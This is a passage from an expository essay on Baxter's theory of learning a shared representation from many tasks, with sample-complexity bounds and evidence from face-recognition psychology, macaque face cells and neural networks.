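$$\sqrt{\frac{|h|+\ln(2/\delta)}{2m}}$$

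A rule with 10,000 weights can have a three-bit description if someone assigned that description before seeing the data. Choosing the description language afterwards would make any rule look simple. For $m=1$, the bound allows an error above 100 per cent, so it is too loose to explain learning from one example. But it shows that a rule can be simple because the learner expected it, however many features the rule uses.

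A good representation does not supply such a prior by itself. In Baxter's worked example, the learner knows the correct representation but considers all output weights about equally likely. After many examples, its expected loss, measured as the extra information needed to encode the next label, falls as $a/2m$, where $a$ is the number of output weights and $m$ is the number of examples. With 50 features, the learner still has to estimate about 50 numbers. The formula holds only for large $m$, so a better prior could still help with the first few examples. To learn Jon's face from one photograph, the learner must know, besides the representation, which output weights correspond to real faces, or assume, as the prototype rule does, that each person's photographs cluster together.

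Premise 2, that few examples suffice only if the output map is simple, therefore holds if "simple" can mean either that the set of possible maps has low capacity or that the learner has good reason to expect some maps over others. Having few features is one way to get low capacity, provided the rule is linear or similarly restricted. A learner with thousands of features can also learn from few examples if it has a good enough prior, so success with few examples does not by itself show that the features are few.

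## How a shared representation can be learned from many tasks

A learner that already has a good representation needs examples only to find an output map. But the representation must first be learned, and it usually contains far more adjustable numbers than an output map. In 1995 Baxter proved that a learner can spread the examples it needs to find those numbers over many tasks.

### One representation and many output maps

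A representation of 10,000-pixel photographs might have 50 features. Each feature is a weighted sum of all the pixels plus a threshold, which a squashing function compresses to between 0 and 1. Each feature therefore has 10,001 adjustable numbers, and the whole representation has 500,050. The output map for one person has only 51. Here $b$ = 500,050 stands for the capacity of the representation and $a$ = 51 for the capacity of the output map. The learner faces $n$ tasks and sees $m$ labelled examples of each.

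A simplified version of Baxter's argument uses only counting. Suppose each adjustable number can take one of $r$ values, and some setting of these numbers solves every task perfectly.

1. All tasks use the same representation, but each has its own output map. The learner therefore has $b+na$ numbers to set, and $r^{\,b+na}$ combinations to choose from.
2. Take any combination whose error, averaged over the tasks, is more than $\varepsilon$. The chance that it still agrees with all $nm$ examples is at most $e^{-\varepsilon nm}$.
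3. The chance that at least one such bad combination agrees with all the examples is therefore at most $r^{\,b+na}e^{-\varepsilon nm}$.
4. To keep this chance below $\delta$, it is enough to have

$$m\ \ge\ \frac1\varepsilon\left[\left(a+\frac bn\right)\ln r+\frac1n\ln\frac1\delta\right]$$

With $r$, $\varepsilon$ and $\delta$ fixed, this gives $m=O(a+b/n)$, so $m$ need be at most a constant multiple of $a+b/n$. Baxter proved a bound of the same form for weights that vary continuously, without assuming a perfect solution. The proof counts how many maps are needed for every other map to be close to one of them, instead of counting settings. For smooth networks with bounded weights, the logarithm of that number grows in proportion to the number of weights.

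| Tasks | Examples per task, $a+b/n$ | Examples in total |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 500,101 | 500,101 |
| 1,000 | 551 | 551,050 |
| 100,000 | 56 | 5,600,050 |

The shared learner has to find only one representation for all 1,000 tasks. A learner that treated the tasks separately would have to find a new representation for each one, so it would still need 500,101 examples per task.

Like the earlier figures for a single task, these give the scale of an upper bound, not a predicted number of examples. Baxter's 2000 version of the bound multiplies them by 6,400, and by further factors, to keep the error on the examples within 0.1 of the true error.

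Training such a network requires only a small change to ordinary practice. The network has one shared body and a separate output for each task. Gradient descent, the standard training method, repeatedly adjusts every weight in the direction that reduces the error. The weights of Jon's output change only in response to examples of Jon's task, but each weight in the shared body changes by the average of the adjustments for all the tasks. An adjustment that helps only with Jon's photographs therefore has little effect on the body.

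### The cost of the next face

Features that work for 1,000 training faces may not work for a new face. A second theorem from Baxter covers new tasks, if the learner draws its training tasks at random from the environment. After training on about $b$ tasks, with about $a+b/n$ examples of each, the features will probably do nearly as well across the environment as on the training tasks. A new task then needs only $O(a)$ examples, because the learner keeps the features and has to find only 51 numbers.

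In the face example, this means about 500,000 training tasks with 52 examples each, or 26 million examples in total. Learning 52 tasks from scratch would take about as many examples, so learning the shared representation saves examples only if the learner will meet many more tasks than that. The guarantee also covers only the average error across tasks. If the average remaining error is 2 per cent, up to one task in five could have a remaining error of 10 per cent.

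Half a million people is far more than anyone learns to recognise. But the theorem covers the worst possible environment, and in 2000 Baxter had been unable to prove that any environment requires so many tasks. An experiment by Baxter and Peter Bartlett suggests that far fewer can be enough. Their network's features contained several hundred thousand adjustable numbers, yet training on 400 Japanese characters made them good enough to classify some 2,600 characters that the network had never seen. Baxter suspected that the bound is loose because it does not account for how simple the output maps are.

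### Whether sharing really saves examples

An upper bound shows that a certain number of examples is enough, but not that fewer would fail. Separate learners might need far fewer than 500,101 examples, and then sharing would save less than the table suggests. Baxter raised this problem in 1996 and asked instead how much information a learner needs, a question that has an exact answer for large numbers of tasks.

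In this version, the learner starts with a prior over possible representations. As the number of tasks grows, the expected information needed to identify each task approaches

$$H+\frac b2\,\frac{\log n}{n}$$

where $H$ is the information that a task would take if the learner already knew the representation. The second term has a simple interpretation. Evidence from $n$ tasks typically fixes each number in the representation to within about $1/\sqrt n$, and writing down a number to that precision takes about $\tfrac12\log n$ bits. There are $b$ such numbers, and the $n$ tasks share the cost.

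Baxter also calculated how well the learner predicts new labels. With a known representation, as the previous section explained, the expected loss falls as $a/2m$. With an unknown one it falls as

$$\frac{1}{2m}\left(a+\frac bn\right)$$

Learning the tasks separately gives a loss of $(a+b)/2m$, so in the face example sharing among 1,000 tasks divides the loss by about 900. The formula has no hidden constant, but like the one for a known representation, it holds only when each task has many examples. Sharing helps only because the representation is unknown, and a learner that knew the true prior would gain nothing by learning tasks together.

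In 2000, Baxter proved a lower bound on the number of examples needed by networks in which every feature and output is either on or off. Any learning method will fail on some set of $n$ tasks if it has fewer than a constant multiple of $a+b/n$ examples per task. This matches the upper bound up to constants and logarithms. Part of the reason is that a network able to label $N$ points in every possible way can still do so when the points are split among $n$ tasks, with $N/n$ points in each, so the earlier limit for a single task carries over.

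### A retina of ten pixels

Baxter tested the theory on an artificial retina, a ring of ten pixels that are each on or off. The images were bars of one to four adjacent lit pixels in any of the ten positions, which makes 40 images. Each task was to answer "yes" or "no" based only on the bar's length, for example "yes" to bars of one or three pixels and "no" to the rest. There are 16 such tasks, and Baxter left out the two that give the same answer to every image. A good representation for the other 14 has to preserve length and discard position.

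The network learned between 1 and 21 tasks at once, with between 1 and 151 examples of each. The tasks were drawn at random, with repeats, from the 14 in the environment. In all three runs, the number of examples per task needed for good results fell as the number of tasks rose. Baxter then took a representation known to be perfect for this environment and learned each of the 14 tasks again, adjusting only the output map. The error fell much faster than when the whole network was trained. With so few tasks in the environment, though, this was a weak test of how well features transfer to unfamiliar tasks.

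Even a representation learned from a single task had a very small remaining error across the environment, because Baxter's measure of a representation assumes the best possible output map. After one task with 111 examples, the features clearly separated bars of three and four pixels but mapped bars of one and two pixels to almost the same place. An output map with very large weights could magnify the tiny difference that remained, but a learner with a few examples would have trouble finding that map. With more tasks, the four lengths moved well apart and new tasks became easier to learn.

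### When sharing means something

Any set of tasks shares a representation in a trivial sense. For 1,000 face tasks, let the first feature be the correct answer to "is this Jon?", the second the correct answer to "is this Mary?", and so on. Each output map then only has to read one feature. But these features are 1,000 separate detectors, like one that recognises only the digit "1", and they may not help with the 1,001st person. They also don't reduce the number of examples needed. If each new task adds a feature with 10,001 adjustable numbers, $b$ grows as fast as $n$ and $b/n$ never falls.

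The claim that tasks share a representation is therefore substantive only if far fewer features than tasks are enough. If the features are linear, with no squashing function, a weighted sum of features is itself a weighted sum of pixels, so a separate learner has only 10,001 numbers to find for each task. Learning 50 shared features requires finding $51+500{,}050/n$ numbers per task, where $n$ is the number of tasks. With 50 tasks this is 10,052, slightly more than learning them separately. Sharing first reduces the count at 51 tasks, when tasks outnumber features and the figure falls to about 9,856.

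The minimum number of features depends on the tasks. Uselis, Dittadi and Oh (2026) proved in *Compositional Generalization Requires Linear, Orthogonal Representations in Vision Embedding Models* that a representation must have at least $k$ dimensions for linear rules to classify $k$ concepts correctly in every combination. Suppose the concepts are whether a person has a beard, wears glasses and is smiling. They have eight combinations, so the three rules must divide the representation into eight regions. Two features aren't enough, because each rule would be a straight line across a plane, and three lines divide a plane into at most seven regions. In artificial tests, one standard training method came close to the minimum of $k$ dimensions, while another typically needed about $2k$.

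The limit does not depend on how many values each concept has. This matters for faces because identity is a single concept with billions of values, and each person has exactly one of them. If all photographs of a person map to one point on a circle, and each person has a different point, a straight line can separate any one person from all the others. Two features are then enough for any number of people, in principle. But with 1,000 people evenly spaced on a circle of radius 1, the best line for separating one person from the rest passes within about 0.00001 of the nearest points, so a tiny error in a feature would change the answer. A usable representation needs more features, and the theorem does not determine how many.

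### Training tasks must differ in the right ways

Even when training tasks far outnumber features, they must vary enough to determine the whole representation. Researchers call this requirement task diversity. Suppose that 1,000 training tasks all concern people who differ only in the upper half of the face. The learner can fit their labels without measuring the chin, so it will struggle with a new person whose chin is the only distinctive feature. With linear output maps, each task has a list of 50 output weights, and together these lists must span all 50 dimensions of the representation. If they span only 30, the training labels do not determine the other 20.

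Baxter's second theorem deals with the problem by assuming that a great many tasks are drawn at random. *The Benefit of Multitask Representation Learning* (Maurer, Pontil and Romera-Paredes, 2016) also assumes random tasks. Its guarantee for new tasks contains a term that shrinks only as $1/\sqrt n$, where $n$ is the number of training tasks, even if each of those tasks has unlimited examples, because a random selection of tasks can always miss a kind that turns up later.

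Du, Hu and colleagues (2020), in *Few-Shot Learning via Learning the Representation, Provably*, assumed diversity directly: the output weights of the training tasks cover every dimension of the representation about equally. For $k$ linear features of $d$ pixels, their bound on the error of a new task with $m'$ examples then scales as

$$\frac{dk}{nm}+\frac{k}{m'}$$

All $nm$ training examples now contribute to learning the representation. With 10,000 pixels and 50 features, 100 training tasks with 50,000 examples each bring the first part to 0.1, and 500 examples of the new task bring the second to 0.1 as well. Separate learning would need 50,000 examples of the new task to bring its corresponding figure, $d/m'$, down to the same total of 0.2. So 100 well-chosen tasks can be enough where Baxter's general theorem requires half a million. This depends on an assumption about the tasks that a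 learner cannot easily check.

Du and colleagues also proved that sharing a representation can help even when the representation is high-dimensional, provided that the overall size of the weights is limited. Tripuraneni, Jordan and Jin extended the analysis to general features and output maps in *On the Theory of Transfer Learning* (2020). They found that, for diverse tasks, the total number of training examples needed scales as $b+na$ and the number needed for a new task scales as $a$, as in Baxter's bounds.

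All this assumes a fair number of examples for each training task, but people may hear a new word only once or twice. *Metalearning with Very Few Samples Per Task* (Aliakbarpour, Bairaktari and colleagues, 2024) considers $k$ linear features with linear yes-or-no output maps and makes no assumption about how the inputs are distributed. With $k+1$ examples per task, learning the representation is impossible, however many tasks there are, because linear rules on $k$ features can typically label $k+1$ points in any way, so a poor representation fits the examples as well as a good one. With $k+2$ examples per task (52 for 50 features), learning is possible, but the number of tasks needed may grow exponentially with $k$.

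If the brain's representation of words had 50 features of this kind, a child could not learn it just from hearing each word labelled once or twice. But this limit can disappear under certain assumptions about the inputs. *Provable Meta-Learning of Linear Representations* (Tripuraneni, Jin and Jordan, 2020) studies tasks whose answers are numbers and whose inputs follow a bell curve. In these tasks, inputs with large positive or negative answers tend to lie along the directions that affect the answers. A method that gives these inputs more weight can find those directions by pooling many tasks, even with one example of each.

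### Eighteen heads on a grid

Edelman and Intrator (1997), in *Learning as formation of low-dimensional representation spaces*, tried to learn a low-dimensional representation of faces. They argued that perception can use few dimensions because the world often varies in few, and their main example was colour. A surface could in principle reflect a different amount of light at every wavelength, which would take infinitely many numbers to describe. But three basic patterns account for over 99 per cent of the variance among a standard set of coloured chips, and three account for a similar share of the variance in daylight. This explains how human colour vision can work with only three kinds of cone cell.

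Edelman and Intrator thought that shapes can be described with few dimensions, because the images of an object that turns or gradually changes shape form a surface of few dimensions. The brain has to recover those dimensions from about a million optic nerve signals. As evidence that people can do this, Edelman and Intrator cited experiments in which researchers generated shapes from a few parameters and then recovered much the same arrangement from people's judgements of similarity. Since the researchers had chosen the parameters, these experiments show that people can recover a simple structure, but not that natural shapes have one.

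For their own test, they took laser scans of nine heads and used PCA to find the two main directions in which the heads differ. They then generated 18 new heads on a three-by-six grid along these directions and rendered each from seven viewpoints within a range of 18 degrees. After filtering, each image was a list of 784 numbers. They trained networks to name the head in an image, using a small middle layer as the representation. The labels did not indicate which heads were similar.

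The grid nevertheless appeared in the middle layer, with similar heads close together. Edelman and Intrator then tested the features on a new task, which divided the 18 heads into two groups of nine.

| Training | Features in the middle layer | Error with learned features | Error with the 784 numbers |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 18 heads | 13 | 2% | 7% |
| All 18 heads | 2 | 10% | 29% |
| Nine of the 18 heads | 9 | 14% | 28% |

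The learned features cut the error by at least half in every case. The third row is the most informative. With nine heads and nine features, the network could have used one feature for each head, which is the trivial kind of sharing. Yet the nine heads it had never seen also fell in their proper places on the grid, although they lay between familiar heads and so were not an entirely new sort of face. The error was lowest with 13 features, even though all the differences between heads came from two numbers. This does not establish that 13 features are better than two, because the error rates with the 784 numbers also differ between the rows. But the results give no sign that using the fewest features works best.

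The choice of labels made a large difference. Two networks trained without labels to reproduce their input failed to find the grid, as did a network trained with a separate label for each view of each head. In the successful runs, all views of a head had the same label, which trained the network to ignore the viewpoint. Training tasks therefore have to teach the learner which information to discard as well as which to keep.

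### Pictures, text and sound in one environment

Baxter treated faces, characters and speech as separate environments. Merging them would give the learner more tasks for learning a representation, but whether this helps depends on how much the domains have in common. Suppose that faces and spoken words each have 1,000 training tasks and need 50 features, with 500,050 adjustable numbers in each set. Learned separately, each task has a scale of 551 examples. If the same 50 features could serve both domains, their adjustable numbers would be spread over 2,000 tasks, and the figure would fall to 301. If the domains had no features in common, the merged representation would need 100 features, and the figure would rise to 601.

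The extra features would also make later learning harder. Learning a new face would require an output map with 101 numbers instead of 51, unless the learner knew in advance to ignore the features for sound. This matters most when examples are few. Wakhloo, Slatton and Chung (2024) calculated in *Neural population geometry and optimal coding of tasks with shared latent structure* that the best representation then compresses the less informative variables. A wider environment is also harder to represent in few dimensions, because it is likely to contain more independent concepts, and the theorem of Uselis and colleagues requires at least one dimension for each concept if linear rules are to read them all.

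In practice, training one network on tasks from different domains can help. Kaiser, Gomez and colleagues (2017), in *One Model To Learn Them All*, trained one network to classify images, write captions, recognise speech, translate and parse sentences. Small separate networks first converted each kind of input into a common format. Joint training greatly improved performance on tasks with little data, while tasks with plenty of data lost little or nothing. This fits the theory, since a task with few examples should benefit most from features learned on other tasks.

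In *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, Huh, Cheung and colleagues (2024) make the bolder claim that networks trained separately, on different kinds of data, end up with similar representations. One of their arguments, which resembles Baxter's, is that fewer representations work for many tasks than for a few, so training a network on more tasks leaves fewer possible representations. They compared image models with language models by giving one the pictures and the other the captions, then checking whether the same items were close neighbours in both. The better the language model, the more its neighbours matched those of the image models. But the highest score for this overlap was only about 0.16 on a scale from 0 to 1, so most of the neighbours differed.

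Uselis and colleagues found that several families of image models also arrange concepts such as shape and size in similar ways. Those families all learned from images paired with captions, which may explain the similarity. In *Objective drives the consistency of representational similarity across datasets*, Ciernik, Linhardt and colleagues (2025) found support for this explanation. The training objective strongly influenced whether two models that looked similar on one collection of images also looked similar on another. Agreement on a single collection is therefore weak evidence of a common representation.

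Huh and colleagues accepted that convergence is limited when different kinds of data carry different information. The caption "a man smiling" does not give the distance between the man's eyes, and neither does a recording of his voice. A system that has to tell his face from others must still learn that feature from pictures.

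## Faces: how few examples people need and how many dimensions suffice

Faces are Baxter's strongest case. In the thesis, Baxter assumed that people learn a face "from just one example". The early memory experiments that seemed to support this tested participants on the same photographs of strangers they had studied, and participants recognised more than 90 per cent of them. When the psychologist Vicki Bruce tested people with new photographs of the same faces in 1982, the recognition rate fell from 90 per cent to 60, as Megreya and Burton (2008) report in *Matching Faces to Photographs*. Much of what the participants had learned was specific to the photograph. Learning a face in Baxter's sense requires recognising it in new pictures.

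### Matching and sorting photographs of strangers

People make many errors in matching unfamiliar faces even when they don't have to remember them. In *Verification of face identities from images captured on video* (1999), Bruce, Henderson and colleagues showed participants a man's face from a high-quality video together with ten photographs, and asked whether he was among the ten and, if so, which one he was. He was present in half the trials. All the pictures were taken on the same day but with different cameras. Participants were wrong on about 30 per cent of trials, whether or not he was among the ten. They did worse when his expression or the angle of his head differed between the pictures, and replaying a short video clip of him as often as they liked helped only slightly.

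Megreya and Burton repeated the test with live people. At Menoufia University in Egypt, 36 young men took turns standing in front of a class for 30 seconds. Five seconds after each man left, the students saw ten photographs. They were right about 70 per cent of the time, no better than students who had seen a still image instead of the man himself. Letting the man stay beside the screen during the test did not help. When other participants compared a live man with a single photograph, they were wrong about 15 per cent of the time, compared with the 50 per cent expected from guessing.

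After seeing one view of a face, people therefore choose the right photograph from ten much more often than the one time in ten expected by chance, but still not reliably.

People sorting photographs of unfamiliar faces often split one person into several, but rarely confuse two people with each other. Jenkins, White and colleagues (2011), in *Variability in photos of the same face*, shuffled 20 downloaded photographs of each of two Dutch celebrities and asked 20 British students to make one pile for each person, without telling them how many people to expect. The students made between 3 and 16 piles, and half made eight or more, when the correct number was two. On average, each student put photographs of the two women in the same pile less than once. Twenty Dutch participants who knew the celebrities sorted the same pictures almost perfectly.

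The British students could tell two people apart, but they could not see that very different pictures showed one person. They accepted too little because they did not know how much these faces could vary. Baxter had nearly the reverse difficulty in mind, in which classifiers such as the one for smiles accept too much and extra photographs of Jon rule them out.

Burton, Kramer and Ritchie (2016), in *Identity From Variation*, applied principal component analysis to many photographs of one person at a time and found that the directions along which one face varies do not carry over well to another. If that is right, a representation shared across faces may not be enough, and even someone who has learned thousands of faces has to learn part of how a new face varies from pictures of that face.

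### Six photographs from one day

More photographs help people learn a face only if they differ in the right ways. Matthews, Ritchie and colleagues (2024), in *Multiple images captured from a single encounter do not promote face learning*, taught Canadian students the faces of three Australian celebrities they did not know. Each student studied one celebrity from a single photograph, another from six frames of one video, and the third from six photographs taken on different days. For each celebrity, the students then had to pick out ten new photographs of her that were mixed with ten photographs of similar-looking women.

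The table shows the students' sensitivity, which is 0 for guessing. A student who favours neither "yes" nor "no" gets about 69 per cent of answers right at a sensitivity of 1 and about 84 per cent at 2.

| Photographs studied | First experiment | Second experiment |
|---|---|---|
| One | 1.56 | 1.61 |
| Six from the same day | 1.39 | 1.41 |
| Six from different days | 2.10 | 2.14 |

Six pictures from one day were no better than one for recognising the person on other days. The students had attended to the pictures, because they recognised nearly all of the new frames from the same video. The theorems about learning from examples explain the result. They assume that examples are drawn independently, but six frames from one interview share the same light, hair and make-up, so they are closer to one example than to six.

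In *Exemplar Variance Supports Robust Learning of Facial Identity*, Murphy, Ipser and colleagues (2015) tested whether seeing more varied photographs helps people learn faces when viewing time is the same. Fifty adults looked at 16 displays, each showing 48 photographs of the same eight people for 48 seconds. Half the participants saw new photographs every time, 96 of each person in all, while the others kept seeing the same six of each. Both groups were then tested on new photographs, cropped to hide the hair and shown for one second. Those who had seen 96 photographs of each person were right 80.8 per cent of the time, and those who had seen six were right 72.9 per cent of the time. The group that saw more photographs was reliably better at recognising the people they had studied (78 per cent against 66), but the groups did not differ significantly in rejecting strangers.

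Murphy and colleagues describe two leading accounts of how variety helps, each of which matches a simple output map from the earlier sections. In the first, people store the pictures they have seen and compare a new picture with the closest one, which is a nearest-neighbour rule. In the second, the visual system averages the pictures, as in a prototype rule, so that passing differences in light and expression cancel out. Both accounts predict that varied photographs help, so we cannot use this experiment to choose between them.

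A few varied pictures make a large difference. Baker and Mondloch (2023), in *Unfamiliar face matching ability predicts the slope of face learning*, tested people after one, three, six and nine photographs of a new face. Sensitivity rose most between one and three. People who were better at matching strangers' faces also gained more from the extra photographs. Learning can also begin quickly. *Objective Neural Markers of Identity Familiarization via Passive Exposure* (2026) found electrical signs of familiarity in the brain within four minutes of viewing good-quality mugshots, but not with degraded images like those from security cameras.

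The premise therefore holds only in a weaker form. People perform well above chance after seeing one photograph, and considerably better after seeing a handful of varied ones. The Dutch participants' near-perfect recognition came from much longer acquaintance, and even 96 photographs per person did not produce it in Murphy's experiment. These results fit the 1996 paper better than the thesis, because in the paper Baxter asked for a few more photographs with different expressions and hair. A handful is still far fewer than the thousands that Baxter expected a network without a useful prior to need. But if people do not learn a face from one example, Baxter loses the reason given in the thesis for thinking that the set of output maps for faces is even smaller than the sets for words and characters.

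### Faces of other races

A representation learned from one set of tasks should work best on similar tasks. People who have mostly met faces of one race should therefore find it harder to learn new faces of another, and they do. *Multi-cultural cities reduce disadvantages in recognizing naturalistic images of other-race faces* measured this with a learning task in which guessing would be right a third of the time. When the test repeated the studied photographs, accuracy was 96.0 per cent for own-race faces and 95.2 per cent for other-race faces. With new photographs, it was 54.9 and 44.7 per cent. Relative to guessing, people learned about twice as much about own-race faces. The disadvantage appeared mainly in recognising the same person in a new photograph, where a good representation should help, and hardly at all in remembering the studied photographs.

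The effect could instead arise because people make less effort with faces from outside their own group, or process them differently. Wang, Laming and Andrews (2022) tested this idea with matching and sorting tasks in *Covariation in the recognition of own-race and other-race faces*. Participants did better with own-race faces, but those who did well with own-race faces also tended to do well with other-race faces. This would be expected if people apply the same perceptual processes to both, and those processes suit own-race faces better.

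It is less certain how much of the own-race bias exposure explains. Wong, Stephen and Keeble (2020), in *The Own-Race Bias for Face Recognition in a Multiracial Society*, studied Malay, Chinese and Indian Malaysians, who grow up among faces of several races. These groups still showed a pronounced own-race advantage when only the eyes, nose and mouth were visible, but the advantage disappeared when the pictures included the hairline and the outline of the face. Participants' reports of their contact with other groups were also evidence against contact as the explanation. Living near people of other races may not be enough to remove the bias if one seldom has to tell them apart, because in the theory's terms one then sees the inputs without learning the tasks.

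The other-race effect is also small compared with the effect of knowing the person. *Two Factors in Face Recognition* (Zhou, Burton and Jenkins, 2021) varied both race and familiarity in one experiment and found that the effect of familiarity was several times larger. The features people already use when they see a new face therefore matter, but people still have much to learn about the individual. We also can't infer the number of features from the other-race effect, because a representation with 50 features and one with 5,000 could both fit the kinds of faces a person has met better than other kinds.

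### Forty components or two hundred

*Low-Dimensional Procedure for the Characterization of Human Faces* (Sirovich and Kirby, 1987) gave the first influential estimate of how many dimensions are needed to represent a face. It applied principal component analysis to photographs of 115 white men, taken under controlled conditions. Each component is itself a face-like image, later known as an eigenface, and adding weighted amounts of these to the average face rebuilds a photograph. About 40 components were enough to rebuild the photographs with a typical error of a few per cent per pixel.

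This number depends on the collection of photographs. 115 photographs can vary around their average in at most 114 directions, so the method could never have returned a figure in the thousands. The photographs also showed only men of one race, in conditions that removed most of the variation in light and pose that makes faces hard to recognise. A rebuilt picture can also have a small average error per pixel and still not look like the right man.

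Meytlis and Sirovich (2007) addressed the last of these problems in *On the Dimensionality of Face Space* by asking people whether they could identify familiar faces from a limited number of components. The best observers needed roughly 100 components, and the average observer needed between 100 and 200. Meytlis and Sirovich regarded these figures as upper bounds because fewer components might be enough if they were better designed.

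Lining up the faces first can improve the components. If one man's mouth is slightly lower than another's, the pixels around it differ even if the mouths are identical, and principal component analysis uses components to describe the difference, as it did with the moving dot. *Information-theoretical analysis of the neural code for decoupled face representation* (Ibáñez-Berganza, Lucibello and colleagues, 2022) compared ordinary eigenfaces with a method that describes shape and texture separately. The method records the positions of 46 landmarks, such as points around the eyes and mouth, warps every face to put the landmarks in their average positions, and analyses the positions and the warped images separately. Storing both sets of components takes extra space, but the warped faces resemble each other so much more that the total description of 400 photographs was shorter. The reduction grew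 with image resolution and was especially large for new expressions on known faces. The method also improved recognition of identity.

A more serious objection is that the variance in the pixels is a poor guide to which features recognition needs, though a low-dimensional set of them can be enough. O'Toole, Abdi and colleagues (1993), in *Low-Dimensional Representation of Faces in Higher Dimensions of the Face Space*, found that the components with the largest variance are best for broad physical categories such as sex, but ranges of components with smaller variance did better at telling known faces from unknown ones. The invented case of many people in varying light and pose had the same pattern.

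The low-variance components are also the hardest to learn. A handful of faces is enough to estimate the leading component closely, but estimates of the low-variance components change from one sample of faces to the next. If the brain's features behave similarly, the ones that separate individuals would depend most on whom a person has met, which would fit the other-race effect.

### Two hundred cells in the macaque brain

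Chang and Tsao (2017), in *The Code for Facial Identity in the Primate Brain*, looked for such features in the responses of individual brain cells in macaques. Macaque brains contain several face patches, small regions where most cells respond more strongly to faces than to other things.

They first had to describe each face by a list of numbers. In *Face representation by deep learning*, Dong, Sun and Hu (2019) set out a version of the procedure, which separates shape and texture as just described. Principal component analysis of the landmark positions gives 25 numbers for shape, and the same analysis of the warped images gives 25 for appearance. Every face becomes a point $p$ in a 50-dimensional space, and any point in the right range can be turned back into a picture of a face.

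Chang and Tsao generated 2,000 artificial faces in this way and showed them to two macaques while recording from 205 cells. For each cell they averaged the faces, giving more weight to those that produced a stronger response:

$$w=\frac{\sum_i r_i\,p_i}{\sum_i r_i}$$

Here $r_i$ is the cell's response to face $i$. If a cell fires more for wide faces, wide faces count for more and the average comes out wider than the ordinary face. The direction of $w$ is the cell's axis. Chang and Tsao found that the position of a face along this one axis predicted much of the response:

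$$r\approx h(w\cdot p)$$

where $h$ is a simple curve. In other words, a cell computes something close to a weighted sum of the 50 numbers.

Suppose, then, that each face were described by only two numbers and a cell's axis ran along the first. The cell should respond equally to the faces (3, 1) and (3, −5), even though they might look nothing like each other. Chang and Tsao constructed faces that differed greatly but only at right angles to a cell's axis, and the cell responded to them almost identically. Many researchers had thought that face cells respond to particular individuals, or to resemblance to a stored face, but neither idea predicts this result.

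Chang and Tsao also estimated the 50 numbers for a face from the cells' activity alone and drew the corresponding picture. If every response is roughly a weighted sum of the 50 unknown numbers, 205 responses give 205 equations, more than enough to estimate the unknowns despite the noise. The reconstructions closely resembled the faces the monkeys had seen.

The important result for Baxter's claim is that a linear rule can recover the features of a face from the responses of these cells. The number 50 is much weaker evidence, because Chang and Tsao chose it when they built the faces, and an experiment that varies faces in 50 ways cannot show whether the cells also respond to a fifty-first. As with the shapes in Edelman and Intrator's examples, the brain recovered a structure that the researchers had put there. Real faces also have moles, scars and wrinkles that the 50 components leave out.

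Later work supports the linear description more than the particular axes. Ibáñez-Berganza and colleagues cite a modelling study in which the shape-and-texture description predicted the macaque cells better than most standard deep networks did. Dong and colleagues tested whether the 50 numbers predict the units of six artificial face-recognition networks. A weighted sum with freely fitted weights predicted them well, but Chang and Tsao's axis model did not. Part of this difference may come from the use of a response-weighted average, which points in the right direction only if the 50 numbers vary independently and by equal amounts. Otherwise it tilts towards the numbers that vary most.

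Other studies question whether the code is specific to faces. Vinken, Prince and colleagues (2023), in *The neural code for "face cells" is not face-specific*, recorded responses in and around the face patches to hundreds of objects. A cell's responses to non-face objects predicted how strongly it preferred faces, and networks trained on general objects captured this relationship better than networks trained to classify faces. The relevant environment may therefore be all objects, with faces as one region of it. But Shi, Bi and colleagues (2023), in *Rapid, concerted switching of the neural code in inferotemporal cortex*, found that the cells use this general code only at first. Within about another 20 milliseconds, they switch to a face-specific code and become sensitive to additional dimensions that help distinguish one face from another.

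In Baxter's two-stage scheme, learning Jon's face adds an output map and leaves the representation unchanged. The finding that fits this scheme least well comes from *Temporal multiplexing of perception and memory codes in IT cortex* (She, Benna and colleagues, 2024), which compared monkeys' responses to familiar and unfamiliar faces. The cells at first encoded both along much the same axes, but later in the response the axes for familiar faces rotated away from those for unfamiliar ones. This suggests that getting to know a face also changes the features, at least in the later part of the response, which could be one reason why familiar faces are so much easier to recognise.

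### Networks with 512 features

In artificial networks, researchers can set the number of features and see what happens. Face-recognition networks commonly turn each photograph into 128 to 512 numbers, and judge that two photographs show the same person if their lists are close enough. Schroff, Kalenichenko and Philbin (2015) trained their network, *FaceNet*, with four sizes of list. They set the threshold so that one in a thousand pairs of different people passed as a match, and counted how many true matches the network accepted:

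| Features | True matches accepted |
|---|---|
| 64 | 86.8% |
| 128 | 87.9% |
| 256 | 87.7% |
| 512 | 85.6% |

The differences are within the margin of error, so eight times as many features brought no measurable benefit for this network. More features might still help with longer training or more people to tell apart.

The features that a network produces may also vary in fewer ways than their number suggests. Gong, Boddeti and Jain (2019), in *On the Intrinsic Dimensionality of Image Representations*, estimated that the 512 features of SphereFace, one of the six networks that Dong and colleagues studied, have an intrinsic dimension of 16. They then trained a second network to compress the 512 numbers into 16 while preserving the distances between photographs. The share of true matches accepted fell from 71.3 to 59.8 per cent on a difficult collection of photographs, again with one false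 match in a thousand. These 16 numbers therefore keep most, but not all, of what SphereFace uses to recognise people. Either the estimate is too low, as such estimates often are, or the second network's 16 numbers are not the best possible.

Similarly, Parde, Colón and colleagues (2021), in *Closing the gap between single-unit and neural population codes*, found that a random 3 per cent of a network's output units was enough to identify faces very accurately. When they applied principal component analysis to the outputs, identity accounted for the most variance, followed by sex and then viewpoint. In O'Toole's photographs, by contrast, the components with the most variance were the wrong ones to keep for recognition. Training the network on many people had enlarged the differences between people relative to everything else, so the largest components of its output are the ones useful for telling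 people apart.

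## Written characters: shared transformations, strokes and one-shot learning

Baxter expected one representation to serve all written characters because the same changes leave any of them recognisable. An A is still an A after a small shift, a slight rotation or a change of size, and the same is true of a 7 or a Japanese kanji. A processing step that removes these changes for one character therefore removes them for all, and Baxter argued in 2000 that it would help with every recognition task in the environment. Slant is another such change, which *Deep Self-Taught Learning for Handwritten Character Recognition* (2010) produces by shifting each row of pixels sideways in proportion to its height, a method that works for any character.

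Characters should therefore suit Baxter's argument better than faces, since Burton and colleagues found that the ways one face varies generalise poorly to other faces. But characters do not share all their variation. For example, learning that some people put a bar through a 7 does not help a reader recognise an A.

### Three thousand kanji

In the thesis, Baxter proposed kanji as a test. There are thousands of kanji, so a learner could train on many and still have plenty left to test how easily it learns new ones.

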